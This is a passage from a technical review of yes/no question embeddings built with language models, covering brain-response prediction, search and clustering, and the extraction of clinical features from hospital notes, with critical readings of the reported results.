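Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. These changes reflect brain activity. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, which recorded about 100,000 voxels per person. The researchers fitted a separate model for each person on 79 or 82 stories and tested it on two other stories.

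The 674 questions came from six prompts. Several asked for questions that would classify sentences from first-person stories, one asked for properties that neuroscience suggests are important to the brain, and one included sentences from the stories. The 376 questions from the first three prompts gave an average correlation of 0.111 between predicted and actual responses, and adding the other 298 raised it only to 0.116.

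At each word of a story, two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered every question about the latest ten words. LLaMA-3 answered twice, with different prompts, and the researchers averaged the three answers, so a feature's value could fall between yes and no. Blood oxygen changes several seconds after the brain activity that causes it, so the regression also included answers from earlier moments.

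QA-Emb's correlation of 0.116 was 26% higher than that of Eng1000, an older readable embedding whose 985 features measure how often a word occurs near other common words. It was 5% higher than BERT's and 7% lower than that of the best LLaMA embedding. All these correlations are low, so the 26% advantage over Eng1000 is a difference of only about 0.024. A correlation of 0.116 means that the model explains about 1.3% of a voxel's variation. The correlations are low partly because the average covers the whole cortex, including areas that respond little to language, and because fMRI is noisy.

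For one of the three people, the researchers also fitted a model with only the 29 questions that the elastic net kept, a list short enough to read in a minute. This model reached 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000. The question with the largest average weight was whether the sentence expresses skepticism or disbelief, followed by whether it includes dialogue.

That ranking is less informative than it looks, because ridge regression divides weight between near-duplicate questions. The two lowest-ranked questions were whether the sentence "mentions" a specific location and whether it "references" one, with importance scores of 0.547 and 0.545 on a scale where the top question scores 1. If their weights have the same sign in most voxels, a single location question might have ranked first.

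### Brain maps of single questions

Each voxel has its own weight for each question, so the weights for one question form a map of the brain. Benara and colleagues found that the map for "Does the sentence involve a description of physical environment or setting?" highlighted areas that earlier research had linked to places and scenes. The map for "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" resembled the known language network. For "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", the weights were concentrated in the right half of the brain. Earlier research offers little support for this pattern, so it could be a new finding or an accident of the fit.

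Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, tested such maps systematically. They began with 606 questions, each standing for a theory such as "some brain areas respond selectively to language about time". They reduced the list to 35 with stability selection, which fits a sparse model to many random subsets of the data and keeps the features it selects most often. They then compared the maps for these questions with three other sources:

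| Compared with | Mean correlation | Questions with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maps compiled automatically from published brain studies | 0.17 | 26 of 27 |
| New scans of one person hearing purpose-written stories | 0.16 | 33 of 35 |
| Maps from the other participants | 0.30 | 35 of 35 |

The new scans are the strongest of these tests, because the researchers controlled what the person heard. They used a method from *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model writes stories whose paragraphs each emphasise one theme. If the location map is right, paragraphs full of locations should activate the voxels with high location weights. In the 1% of voxels the model predicted best, the mean correlation rose to 0.43, but the correlations were statistically significant for only 8 of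 the 35 questions. The maps therefore contain real information, but each one is only roughly accurate.

The researchers also asked experts how important each question would be for predicting brain responses. Only 12 replied, and their ranking correlated weakly (0.31) with how well each question predicted the responses on its own. Questions about technical terms and cultural references predicted much better than the experts expected.

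A signed peer review of the study, published in *Open reviews* (2026), questions what a map can explain. Some voxels may respond more when a story describes a journey, but the word "journey" doesn't explain what those voxels are doing. The reviewer also points out that a linear model using 35 mixtures of the answers, instead of the answers themselves, would predict just as well but produce completely different maps. The two location questions in QA-Emb show a mild form of this problem, since removing one would change the map of the other. A map describes a question's contribution given the other questions on the list, and the brain may not divide language up in the same way.

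### Do 35 questions beat a language model's own embedding?

Singh and colleagues report that their 35-question model predicted fMRI responses 12.0% better than LLaMA embeddings, averaged across eight people. QA-Emb had been 7% worse than LLaMA. When the researchers fitted the models to only five stories per person, about 75 minutes of listening, the advantage grew to 43%.

The review in *Open reviews* gives several reasons to doubt that the questions are better. LLaMA clearly did better for one of the three original participants. For another, the questions' lead disappeared when the models predicted all voxels directly instead of a 100-component summary, which might favour small models. LLaMA was also given only ten words at a time, to match the questions, although it can use much longer contexts. The five-story comparison is also flawed because the researchers used the full training set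 to select the 35 questions. The reviewer suggests reducing the LLaMA embedding to 35 numbers in the same way. If that model did equally well on little data, the advantage would come from having few features rather than from being readable.

The review's more modest conclusion is that the questions predict about as well as the embedding and are easier to interpret, which is enough for a method whose purpose is interpretation.

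The questions predicted electrocorticography (ECoG) recordings less well. ECoG uses electrodes placed on or in the brain and has much finer time resolution than fMRI. The recordings came from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. A model that combined the 35 questions with acoustic features roughly matched GPT-2 XL embeddings at many time lags, but the reviewer notes that the questions alone were among the weakest predictors.

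### Using the answers to examine other models

Neural networks trained on speech predict brain responses well. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) used a QA embedding on the same ECoG recordings to help measure how much of that success simple features could account for. GPT-4 answered 56 questions about each word to represent its meaning, and other features described the sound, the phonemes and the grammar.

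They measured the overlap by variance partitioning. If R² is the share of the brain signal's variation that a model explains, then for readable features A and a speech model B

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B together)

For example, if A alone explains 6%, B alone 8% and both together 9%, then 5% is shared and 3% is unique to B, the speech model. In the real data, the readable features accounted for most of what the speech models explained, and nearly all of it in the models' early layers. The part that reflected meaning increased with the size of the speech model and the length of audio it could use. This approach doesn't require the questions to predict better than other features, but it depends on correct answers. If GPT-4 misjudges the meaning of a passage, the analysis will underestimate how much meaning explains.

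*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) is one of two 2026 papers that compare QA embeddings with other readable features. It replaced yes/no questions with ratings from 0 to 6 on 65 properties that neuroscientists had already proposed, such as colour, movement and pleasantness. Four open language models rated each word in its context. On fMRI scans of seven people, these ratings predicted some variation that the 35 yes/no questions missed, and they overlapped less with grammatical features than the questions did.

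The researchers also collected ratings from 921 people. When the context made a property more or less relevant to a word, the models' ratings moved in the same direction as the human ones, but they were 0.7 to 1.1 points lower on average. A regression can adjust for a constant gap like this, but a reader who takes a single rating at face value would be misled.

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) took features from inside a language model instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to embeddings, and added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are. In brain scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences, the new features predicted responses in language areas better than QA-Emb's 29 questions did. However, the regression could use any of about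 32,000 features for each voxel, while the 29 questions came from an earlier experiment with continuous stories.

People have to work out what a sparse feature means by reading the texts that activate it most, a step that question features don't need. Lepori and colleagues labeled one sparse feature "scenery" because it responded to descriptions of places. Two others turned out to track only the number of tokens in a sentence.

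### Search and clustering

Benara and colleagues also tried QA embeddings on web search. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 questions, and LLaMA-3 8B answered them for 4,000 search queries and 5,210 documents. The researchers learned one multiplier per question from a quarter of the queries and tested on the rest. The main score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right document comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

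| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Right document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.37 | 28% |
| Counts of three-word phrases | 0.39 | 30% |
| QA-Emb | 0.45 | 34% |
| BM-25 | 0.77 | 69% |
| BM-25 and QA-Emb combined | 0.80 | 71% |

BM-25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It easily beats the yes/no questions, probably because a search often depends on one name or unusual term, which a list of general questions is unlikely to cover. Adding the questions to BM-25 improves results a little, but requires 2,000 answers per document.

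For clustering, the researchers generated 25 questions for each of four datasets and used the answers to all 100 as each text's embedding. They measured how much further apart texts from different classes were than texts from the same class. The average score was 0.095. GPT-4 then selected the questions relevant to each dataset, which doubled the score to 0.191.

People can adapt a QA embedding this way without any training because its dimensions are in plain language. But the test was easy. GPT-4 kept an average of about 26 questions per dataset, close to the 25 originally written for each, so it may have mostly picked out those same questions.

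### Writing questions by contrast

In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted one list of questions that would work for many tasks. They argue that prompts like those for QA-Emb produce generic questions, which get a "yes" for too many texts. Their method, contrastive question generation, shows the language model what each question should exclude.

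Their example is picking out whales and dolphins from other animals. "Does it live in water?" also gets a yes for sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also gets a yes for giraffes. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" gets a yes for whales and dolphins but not for sharks or giraffes.

For real texts, the method works as follows:

1. An ordinary embedding model converts a large collection of texts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
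2. For each cluster, a language model receives some texts from inside it, some from neighbouring clusters and some from further away. It writes questions that should get a "yes" only for the texts inside.
3. The language model answers each question for a few new texts, which gives the question a quality score.
4. The system keeps the best questions from each cluster and drops any that closely resemble a question already on the list.

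The quality score is

quality = (share of "yes" inside the cluster) − (share of "yes" outside it)

For example, if four of five texts inside the cluster get a "yes" and one of five outside it does, the quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A question that gets the same answer for every text scores 0. With only ten test texts, the score changes in steps of 0.2, so it can filter out bad questions but can't rank good ones precisely.

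### Answers without asking the question

Asking every question about every text is too expensive at this scale. Sun and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million web passages would cost $244,551, even with 20 questions per call. The alternative is distillation, which trains a small, cheap model to imitate a large model's answers.

Benara and colleagues distilled their 674 questions into a single RoBERTa network with one output per question. They trained it on LLaMA's answers to about 123,000 ten-word passages, and it then produced all 674 answers in one pass. On new stories, 88.5% of its answers matched LLaMA's. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain responses barely changed, from 0.114 to 0.111, or to 0.113 when the network gave probabilities instead of yes/no answers. Each brain prediction combines many questions and passages,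 so individual errors tend to cancel out, but this doesn't help someone reading a single answer.

In their system, CQG-MBQA, Sun and colleagues keep an existing embedding model unchanged and train a small classifier for each question to predict the language model's answer from the embedding. Each classifier needs answers for about 1,000 texts. The total cost for the 8.8 million passages falls to $41, and 96% of the predicted answers match the language model's. That percentage may make the classifiers seem better than they are. The system is designed to generate questions to which most texts get a "no", so a classifier that always answered "no" could also match most of the time.

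In both systems, no language model reads the question when a new text arrives. The question's wording influenced the training data, but afterwards it is only a label on an output. This has several consequences:

- Rewording a question doesn't change its answers unless someone collects new ones and trains the classifier again. Adding a question requires the same work.
- Nobody can ask for the sentence that supports an answer, because the classifier produces only a number.
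- In CQG-MBQA, the answers can't contain any information that is missing from the embedding. If the embedding doesn't record whether a study involved human participants, the classifier can only guess from something related, such as a medical topic.
- The same text always gets the same answers. This makes results reproducible, but repeating a question can no longer reveal that the model is unsure.

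The third point threatens answer faithfulness, because an answer may reflect the text's topic rather than the question. In a published example from a later version of the system, the text is a web search, "what level is blood pressure too low". The system answered "yes" to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" A search query isn't an article, and few readers would agree with that answer. The system may have answered "yes" because the query is about medicine, but one example isn't enough to tell.

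### How many questions a reader has to check

Embedding systems usually measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. When all the answers are 0 or 1, this becomes

similarity = (questions with "yes" for both texts) / √(number of "yes" for text 1 × number of "yes" for text 2)

If one text has 40 yeses, the other has 90, and 30 questions get a yes for both, the similarity is 30 / √(40 × 90) = 0.5. Sun and colleagues use the 30 shared yeses as a measure of cognitive load, the number of questions a person must read to see why the texts count as similar. The measure doesn't count questions on which the texts differ, although those lower the similarity.

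By this measure, CQG-MBQA has an average load of 449 questions per pair of texts, compared with 1,467 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb. Even 449 is far more than anyone would read to understand one comparison. The contrastive questions also did better on a standard test of how well similarity scores agree with human ratings, scoring 77.6 compared with 65.2 for the QA-Emb style. The best opaque embedding scored 85.9.

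In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) address this by arranging the questions in four levels, from general to specific. They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each of these into five, and repeat the split twice more. At every level, GPT-4o-mini writes contrastive questions for each cluster, and classifiers predict the answers from an embedding, as in CQG-MBQA. The table shows the average scores for each level used alone on three tasks, which are scored on different scales.

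| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most general) | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 (most specific) | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

More questions give better results but also a higher cognitive load. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise, because the fourth adds a lot of reading for a small gain. The gain is small for similarity and clustering, but for search the fourth level still adds more than four points, which fits the earlier finding that searches depend on specifics. Even at the fourth level, the questions score well below BM-25, which averages 43.2 on the same search datasets.

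The threshold for a "yes" involves a similar choice. The classifiers produce probabilities, and the system performed best when it counted anything above about 0.3 as a "yes". A higher threshold leaves fewer shared yeses to read but loses detail, while a lower one produces yeses that a person would call "no". With a strict threshold of 0.7, a few hundred general questions did better than the same number of specific ones, because most texts got a "no" to nearly every specific question.

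Oda and colleagues also link each question to a more general one on the level above. A language model turns both questions into statements, and a second model estimates whether the specific statement implies the general one. For example, "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" belongs under "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?" The system shows only the general questions, without repeats, which gives the reader less to take in. It still computes similarity from the specific questions, so the scores don't change.

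The reader then sees only a summary of the calculation. For many pairs of levels, the specific question implied the general one in a little over two thirds of cases, so a sizeable share of the summaries are inexact. Rudin's objection to explanations that only approximate a model applies to these summaries, although a suspicious reader can still look up the specific questions.

The researchers calculated cognitive load from the vectors rather than measuring it in people. Nobody in these experiments had to use the questions to explain why two texts were similar, so it is unknown whether 50 general questions are easier to understand than 200 specific ones.

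## Extracting clinical features from patient notes

One wrong answer hardly matters in an embedding that contains thousands, but a clinical model may use only five answers, and a hospital may treat a patient differently because of them. Clinical teams therefore have to choose their few questions carefully and check the answers against the patients' records.

### What the tables leave out

The tables in a patient's hospital record hold laboratory results, prescriptions and diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The rest of the record is free text written by doctors and nurses, which often contains facts that the tables lack, such as whether the patient lives alone.

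In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025) measured this gap at Nantes University Hospital. They trained a fairly small language model, Flan-T5-Large, to find 13 kinds of social information in notes. It found at least one such fact for 95.8% of patients, whereas the ICD codes contained one for only 2.8%. This comparison slightly overstates the notes' advantage, because even a passing mention of a patient's wife counts. The model's F1 was above 0.80 for tobacco, alcohol and living situation, but lower for housing, income and employment status, which had few training examples or very varied wording.

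The ICD has codes for social circumstances, called Z codes, but staff seldom use them, according to *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (2026). Hospitals also have questionnaires about social needs, but staff may skip them when time is short, and some patients are reluctant to answer.

Staff do use the codes for substance use, but these codes leave out much of the detail. *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes* (2025) explains that clinicians often diagnose using the finer criteria of the DSM-5, a psychiatric manual, but then have to enter an ICD code. The finer diagnosis is often recorded only in the note.

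### From a clinical idea to a column of answers

A team first has to define the feature, including borderline cases such as a patient who gave up smoking last month. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* (2026) describes Brim, a tool in which clinicians write down what to extract, how to settle ambiguous terms and when to leave the value empty. They also decide whether the feature has one value per note or one per patient. If it has one per patient, they need a rule for conflicting notes.

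The definition also needs a time limit, as with the founder profiles. For the HACHI model of head injuries in children, Feng and colleagues used only the History and Physical section of emergency doctors' notes, and included other notes only if staff had written them before the CT scan. These limits still let through the diagnoses from other hospitals that inflated the first round's results.

Some features are about time, such as when a patient had a transplant. *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes* (2026) uses a date that appears near the mention of the event if there is one, and otherwise the date of the note. It rejects impossible dates. The note's date can be wrong for the event when a recent note mentions an old transplant without saying when it took place.

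The next step is to write a question whose answer a doctor can check in the note. "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" is probably such a question, but "Is the patient at risk of death?" is not, as McInerney and colleagues point out. The HACHI team began every question with "Does the note mention the patient having", so that the answer depends on what the note says about the patient.

Questions should also not presuppose an answer. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list a patient's discontinued medications, "if any". When the patient had stopped none, the model usually listed at least one that the patient was still taking. The researchers avoided this by asking for every medication and its status.

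After choosing a model, the team should fix the prompt, settings and output format before extracting anything. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* (2026) warns that repeated runs on the same note can otherwise give different results.

Clinicians validate the language model's answers by answering the same questions for a sample of patients whose notes were not used to develop the prompts. They should do this without seeing the model's answers. In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (2026), a study of lymphedema, reviewers instead compared each output with its source text and marked it wrong if the two conflicted. This is quicker, but reviewers can easily accept a plausible answer that they would not have given themselves. It makes sense to fit the top model only after validating the answers.

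### Which models may see the notes

Patient notes are confidential, so a hospital can't always use the most accurate model. It can instead run an open model on its own computers. McInerney and colleagues did this with Flan-T5-XXL, a larger relative of the model in the Nantes study. Flan-T5-XXL fitted on a single graphics card with 46 gigabytes of memory.

Local models come with restrictions too. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) worked on the computing cluster of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They ruled out two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen, for regulatory reasons, despite favourable reports. The two candidates that met their requirements were Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Google's medical model MedGemma 3 (27 billion). The smaller MedGemma 3 was more accurate, at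 69.3% against 59.4%.

Another solution is to use a commercial model through an interface that the hospital has approved for patient data. Stanford's hospital and medical school run one called Secure GPT. When Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to study hospital readmissions, they used a version of GPT-4o that complied with the rules on protected health information.

Agrawal and colleagues showed a third way in 2022, when the terms of use for many medical datasets prohibited sending the text to services such as OpenAI's. They had GPT-3 expand abbreviations in a public set of notes and trained a much smaller model, PubMedBERT, on its answers. They then ran the small model on notes from MIMIC-III, a hospital database that they could not send to GPT-3. It expanded 78% of the abbreviations correctly, compared with 74% for a model trained on millions of MIMIC notes. Embedding systems use the same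 technique, distillation, to save money, and it has the same drawbacks here.

### CHiLL's four prediction tasks

CHiLL dates from 2023, when the language models that answer the questions were much weaker, but McInerney and colleagues tested nearly every step of the method. Their team included a radiologist, Geoffrey Young.

Three of the four tasks used MIMIC-III. They were to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, and "phenotypes", which are groups of diagnoses such as chronic kidney disease. The researchers turned the ten most common ICD codes into questions of the form "Does this mean the patient has …?", so that the real codes could serve as a reference. They added two more questions, which asked whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening.

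For the fourth task, the radiologist wrote 105 questions about chest X-ray reports. Some are as simple as "Does this patient have clear lungs?", while others are about specialist signs such as Kerley B lines. The top model used the answers to predict 12 labels, including pneumonia and fracture. A program called CheXpert had produced these labels from the same reports.

Flan-T5 read up to four passages per patient, each at most 512 tokens long, and the system kept the highest answer to each question. The table shows the AUCs, averaged over the labels for phenotypes and X-rays. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained on clinical notes, and the researchers trained it further for each task.

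| Input to the prediction | Phenotypes | Readmission | Death | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard answers | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Soft answers | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Real ICD codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| Counts of 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| Counts of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
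| Asking Flan-T5 for the outcome | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

Hard answers lowered the AUC by between 0.02 and 0.09 compared with soft ones. McInerney and colleagues conclude that it helps to keep the model's uncertainty. But the results for death in hospital suggest that soft answers may also contain other information. With only the ten code questions, soft answers scored 0.752, hard answers 0.699 and the real codes 0.697, so almost all of the soft answers' advantage over the codes came from the fractions. Perhaps Flan-T5 gave a more confident "yes" to a diagnosis when the note described a sicker patient. The top model would then be using severity, which the questions don't ask about.

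Adding the researchers' two questions raised the soft-answer score for predicting death from 0.752 to 0.806. One of them, whether the condition is life-threatening, is close to the outcome being predicted.

The real codes did much better on phenotypes, but the phenotypes themselves come from ICD codes. On readmission, soft answers did slightly worse than the codes, and the intervals overlap.

Word counts with a 30,000-word vocabulary beat the questions on every task. When the vocabulary was limited to 100 words, the questions did better on every task, but by no more than 0.022, which is within the margin of error. The word counts had an unfair advantage on the X-ray reports, because the reports often contain the name of the label that CheXpert extracts from them.

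The small models built on the questions were more competitive with ClinicalBERT when there was little training data. ClinicalBERT kept improving as the researchers added examples, whereas the small models stopped improving early. More questions might have improved their best performance. When the researchers removed X-ray questions at random, performance fell in a way that suggested the list was still too short, and the radiologist noticed many missing features while reading reports.

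He read those reports to check the answers, since no reference answers existed for his own questions. He marked which features applied to each of 50 reports. The rankings from Flan-T5's soft answers matched his marks much better than the MIMIC rankings had matched ICD codes, partly because the codes often don't match the contents of a note.

### Do the weights make medical sense?

Before seeing any weights, the radiologist had also recorded which of his 105 questions should support each label. For each label, McInerney and colleagues then ranked the questions by weight and calculated an AUC, which is the probability that a question the radiologist had chosen has a higher weight than one he had not.

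The average AUC was 0.67, better than chance but far from close agreement. The AUC was 0.84 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) but only 0.29 for lung opacity, well below chance. For five of the 12 labels, the question with the highest weight was one he had chosen. Some of the disagreement may come from gaps in his advance list, which the researchers say was not necessarily complete.

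One weight in the fitted model had the wrong sign. An "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung, suggests a pneumothorax, which can make part of the lung collapse (atelectasis). A "yes" to the question about apical lucency should therefore have made atelectasis more likely, but the weight made it less likely.

McInerney and colleagues suspect that the cause is how radiologists write reports. A pneumothorax is an emergency, and a radiologist who finds one may not look for or report the less important atelectasis. Radiologists call this habit "satisfaction of search". If the explanation is right, the model had correctly learned what radiologists write, which differs from what patients have. The researchers did not test the explanation, but they thought of it because they could read the model's weights and saw one that looked wrong.

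The HACHI team had a similar surprise in its second round, when a "yes" to a question about having a normal score on a coma scale raised the predicted risk of brain injury. The team then changed the search to accept a question only if its weight had the sign that the language model predicted from medical knowledge. Doctors will find the resulting model more believable, but the same rule would have removed the apical lucency weight before anyone could investigate its cause.

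Readable answers can also expose errors in the labels. In one X-ray report, CHiLL predicted edema, or fluid in the lungs, where CheXpert had found none. The radiologist judged that the answers that had contributed most to the prediction, "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", described the report accurately, although these findings more often point to pneumonia. After reading the whole report, he decided that the prediction was right and the CheXpert label was wrong. The researchers had picked this case because edema seemed to fit, so it doesn't show how often such "false positives" are correct.

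In another report, the model correctly predicted pneumonia even though one of its weights was wrong. Flan-T5 had found consolidation, a typical sign of pneumonia, but the top model counted it as evidence against the disease. Because the answers and the weights are separate, the researchers could see that the mistake was in the weights.

### Adding note features to hospital models

CHiLL used public data and proxy tasks, while Feng and colleagues applied BC-LLM to a real hospital problem. The hospital's data science team had a model that used laboratory results and other tabular data to predict readmission for patients with heart failure, with an AUC of 0.60. The researchers kept its prediction as one input and used BC-LLM to search the notes for four more features. They trained the new model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others.

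The AUC rose from the old model's 0.60 to 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.70. Feng and colleagues call this substantially better, but the interval includes 0.60, so the gain could be due to chance. The other ways of adding note features did not help. A single round of questions and the boosting method both scored 0.59, and word counts scored 0.52.

The clinicians' ratings give clearer support. Four clinicians rated how well each model's features should predict readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The researchers had rewritten the tabular features as questions, so the raters could not tell which model a feature came from. BC-LLM's features averaged 2.5, and no other model's averaged more than 2.1.

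A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the question lists that BC-LLM kept. The clinicians said substance dependence was a known cause of readmission but was rarely recorded in the tables. They also liked features that pointed to something the hospital could do, such as booking follow-up appointments or choosing medication that is easier to take. "Complex medical history" appeared in 59% of the lists, but it is less concrete, and two doctors could easily disagree about whether it applies to a patient.

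The improvement was larger in the head-injury project. The final five-question HACHI model had an AUC of 0.91. PECARN, the checklist that emergency doctors most often use to decide which children need a CT scan, scored 0.75 when the team extracted its items from the same notes. A longer, unrefined list of risk factors scored 0.88, so most of the gain over PECARN didn't require the repeated rounds of refinement. PECARN's designers wanted to miss as few injuries as possible, so comparing AUCs puts it at a disadvantage. But HACHI also gave fewer false alarms when the researchers set all the models to catch the same share of injuries.

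A model can have a good overall AUC but perform poorly at one site. Before the last round, the head-injury model had an AUC of 0.93 at the Oakland hospital and only 0.71 at Mission Bay in San Francisco. Three quarters of the patients came from Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more severe cases, and loss of consciousness was a much better predictor there. Weighting the two hospitals equally when fitting the model raised Mission Bay's AUC to 0.80 and left Oakland's unchanged.

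### SNOW: agents that define and check the features

Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, tried to automate the whole process from definition to validation. Their system, SNOW, predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years of treatment. It consists of several agents, each of which is a language model with instructions for one part of the work:

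1. The discovery agent reads the notes and proposes features that the tables don't already contain, with instructions for finding them.
2. The extraction agent looks for each feature in each note.
3. The validation agent compares a sample of the values with the notes. It can accept the feature, drop it, order a new extraction with revised instructions, or ask for a correction.
4. The post-processing agent makes such corrections, for example by converting values to a common format, and returns the feature to the validation agent.
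5. The last agent writes short programs that combine features, such as the highest value across several regions of the prostate.

Many of these features are numbers rather than yes/no answers, and they are hard to extract. For example, some biopsy reports give the share of a tissue sample that contains cancer, while others give only the cancer's length in millimetres, which the reader must divide by the sample length stated elsewhere.

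For comparison, a team of oncologists and data scientists spent a year defining features and extracting them by hand for the same 147 patients. A language model also extracted the clinicians' features by following their detailed instructions. The researchers added each set of features to the baseline tabular data and fitted a penalised logistic regression.

| Features | Mean AUC | Spread over 50 repeats |
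|---|---|---|
| Tabular data only | 0.691 | ± 0.079 |
| With clinicians' features, extracted by a language model | 0.732 | ± 0.051 |
| With SNOW's features | 0.761 | ± 0.046 |
| With clinicians' features, extracted by hand | 0.771 | ± 0.036 |

Wang and colleagues also tried 14 kinds of word counts and embeddings. None improved on the tabular data alone, probably because they produce too many numbers for so few patients.

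Wang and colleagues conclude that SNOW matched the clinicians, but the study is too small to establish that. The cancer returned in only 11 of the 147 patients. The spread in the table comes from dividing the same patients in 50 different ways, so it doesn't reflect how much the result would change with new patients. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.94 for an AUC of 0.77 from a sample like this.

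Similar AUCs also don't show that SNOW extracted the right values. Its validation agent is a language model too, and may misread a report in the same way as the extraction agent. SNOW ran without human help, but the researchers designed its steps after more than a year of meetings in which clinicians explained how they read these notes.

### How extraction compares with chart review

Chart review, in which a trained person reads the record and fills in a form, is the usual standard for judging extracted features. Neuse and colleagues compared it with language models for patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Their records are a hard test because a typical patient has about 280 notes. For every value, the model had to return a quotation and the number of the note it came from.

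An experienced clinician created reference answers for 38 patients. The table shows how MedGemma did without human help. Sensitivity is another name for recall.

| Kind of feature | Example | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Smoking history | 100% | 100% |
| Stated fact | Removal of the appendix | 97% | 99% |
| Date | Date of diagnosis | 97% | 98% |
| Fact about relatives | Crohn's disease in the family | 87% | 72% |
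| Biopsy finding | Type of abnormal cell growth (dysplasia) | 95% | 62% |
| Clinical judgement | Disease behaviour | 68% | 65% |
| Scattered across notes | Cancer in the family | no values found | no values found |

For dysplasia, the high accuracy hides the fact that MedGemma missed more than a third of the values in the reference.

MedGemma's overall accuracy was 69.3%, which includes scores of zero on three features for which it found nothing. It averaged 92% on the other nine. It invented a value in 1.2% of the cases checked.

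Four junior doctors and students then reviewed patients by hand, agreeing with the reference 68% of the time and taking a median of 9.4 minutes per patient. When they corrected MedGemma's output instead, they agreed 89% of the time and took a median of 3.6 minutes. The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is 10 to 32 percentage points. People working by hand probably missed facts that appeared in only one of hundreds of notes. However, the 89% depends on a person checking every value, which is impractical for a prediction model that uses thousands of records, so MedGemma's unaided results better indicate the quality of the data such a model would receive.

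Negation and changes over time are harder to extract than plainly stated facts. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (2026) reported good results for diabetes and obesity, which notes usually state plainly, and worse results for pain and family history. The difficulties it lists include working out which words in a sentence a "no" applies to, and telling a confirmed condition from one that the patient denies or the doctor is only considering. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly classified 85–89% of medications as active, discontinued or neither. It was unlikely to use "neither", the rarest status, unless the prompt contained an example of it.

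Features that require inference from several facts are harder still. *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* (2025) tested whether a model could recognise bloodstream infections caused by a catheter in a large vein. The model had to rule out other sources and decide whether the bacteria were a real infection or harmless contamination from the skin. It identified 16 of 20 cases but correctly ruled out a catheter infection in only 7 of 20 patients who did not have one.

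Most of these errors occurred because the model had received only the blood culture results and the two latest progress notes. In 11 of its 17 disagreements with the hospital's specialists, the deciding fact was elsewhere in the record. When the researchers supplied that fact, the model corrected 10 of the 11, which raised its results to 18 of 20 and 15 of 20. These figures are optimistic because the researchers knew which cases were wrong and which fact was missing, while a real system would have to find that fact among all the others in the record.

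Tests on artificial notes make extraction look easier than it is. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025), a model extracted 14 facts from each of 40 invented cancer letters with more than 99% accuracy, slightly better than a person. Real records are longer and less consistent, and the people who review them also make mistakes. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) compared a model's values with those staff had entered during routine work in radiation oncology. The two matched 83.8% of the time on the test data, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the staff's values were wrong.

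## Checking whether the answers are right and consistent

The clinical studies mostly measured accuracy, meaning how often a model's answers match the reference answers. Models can also be tested for consistency, which means that an answer stays the same when someone rewords the question, changes the order of the questions or runs the prompt again. Consistency is easy to test because it requires no reference answers.

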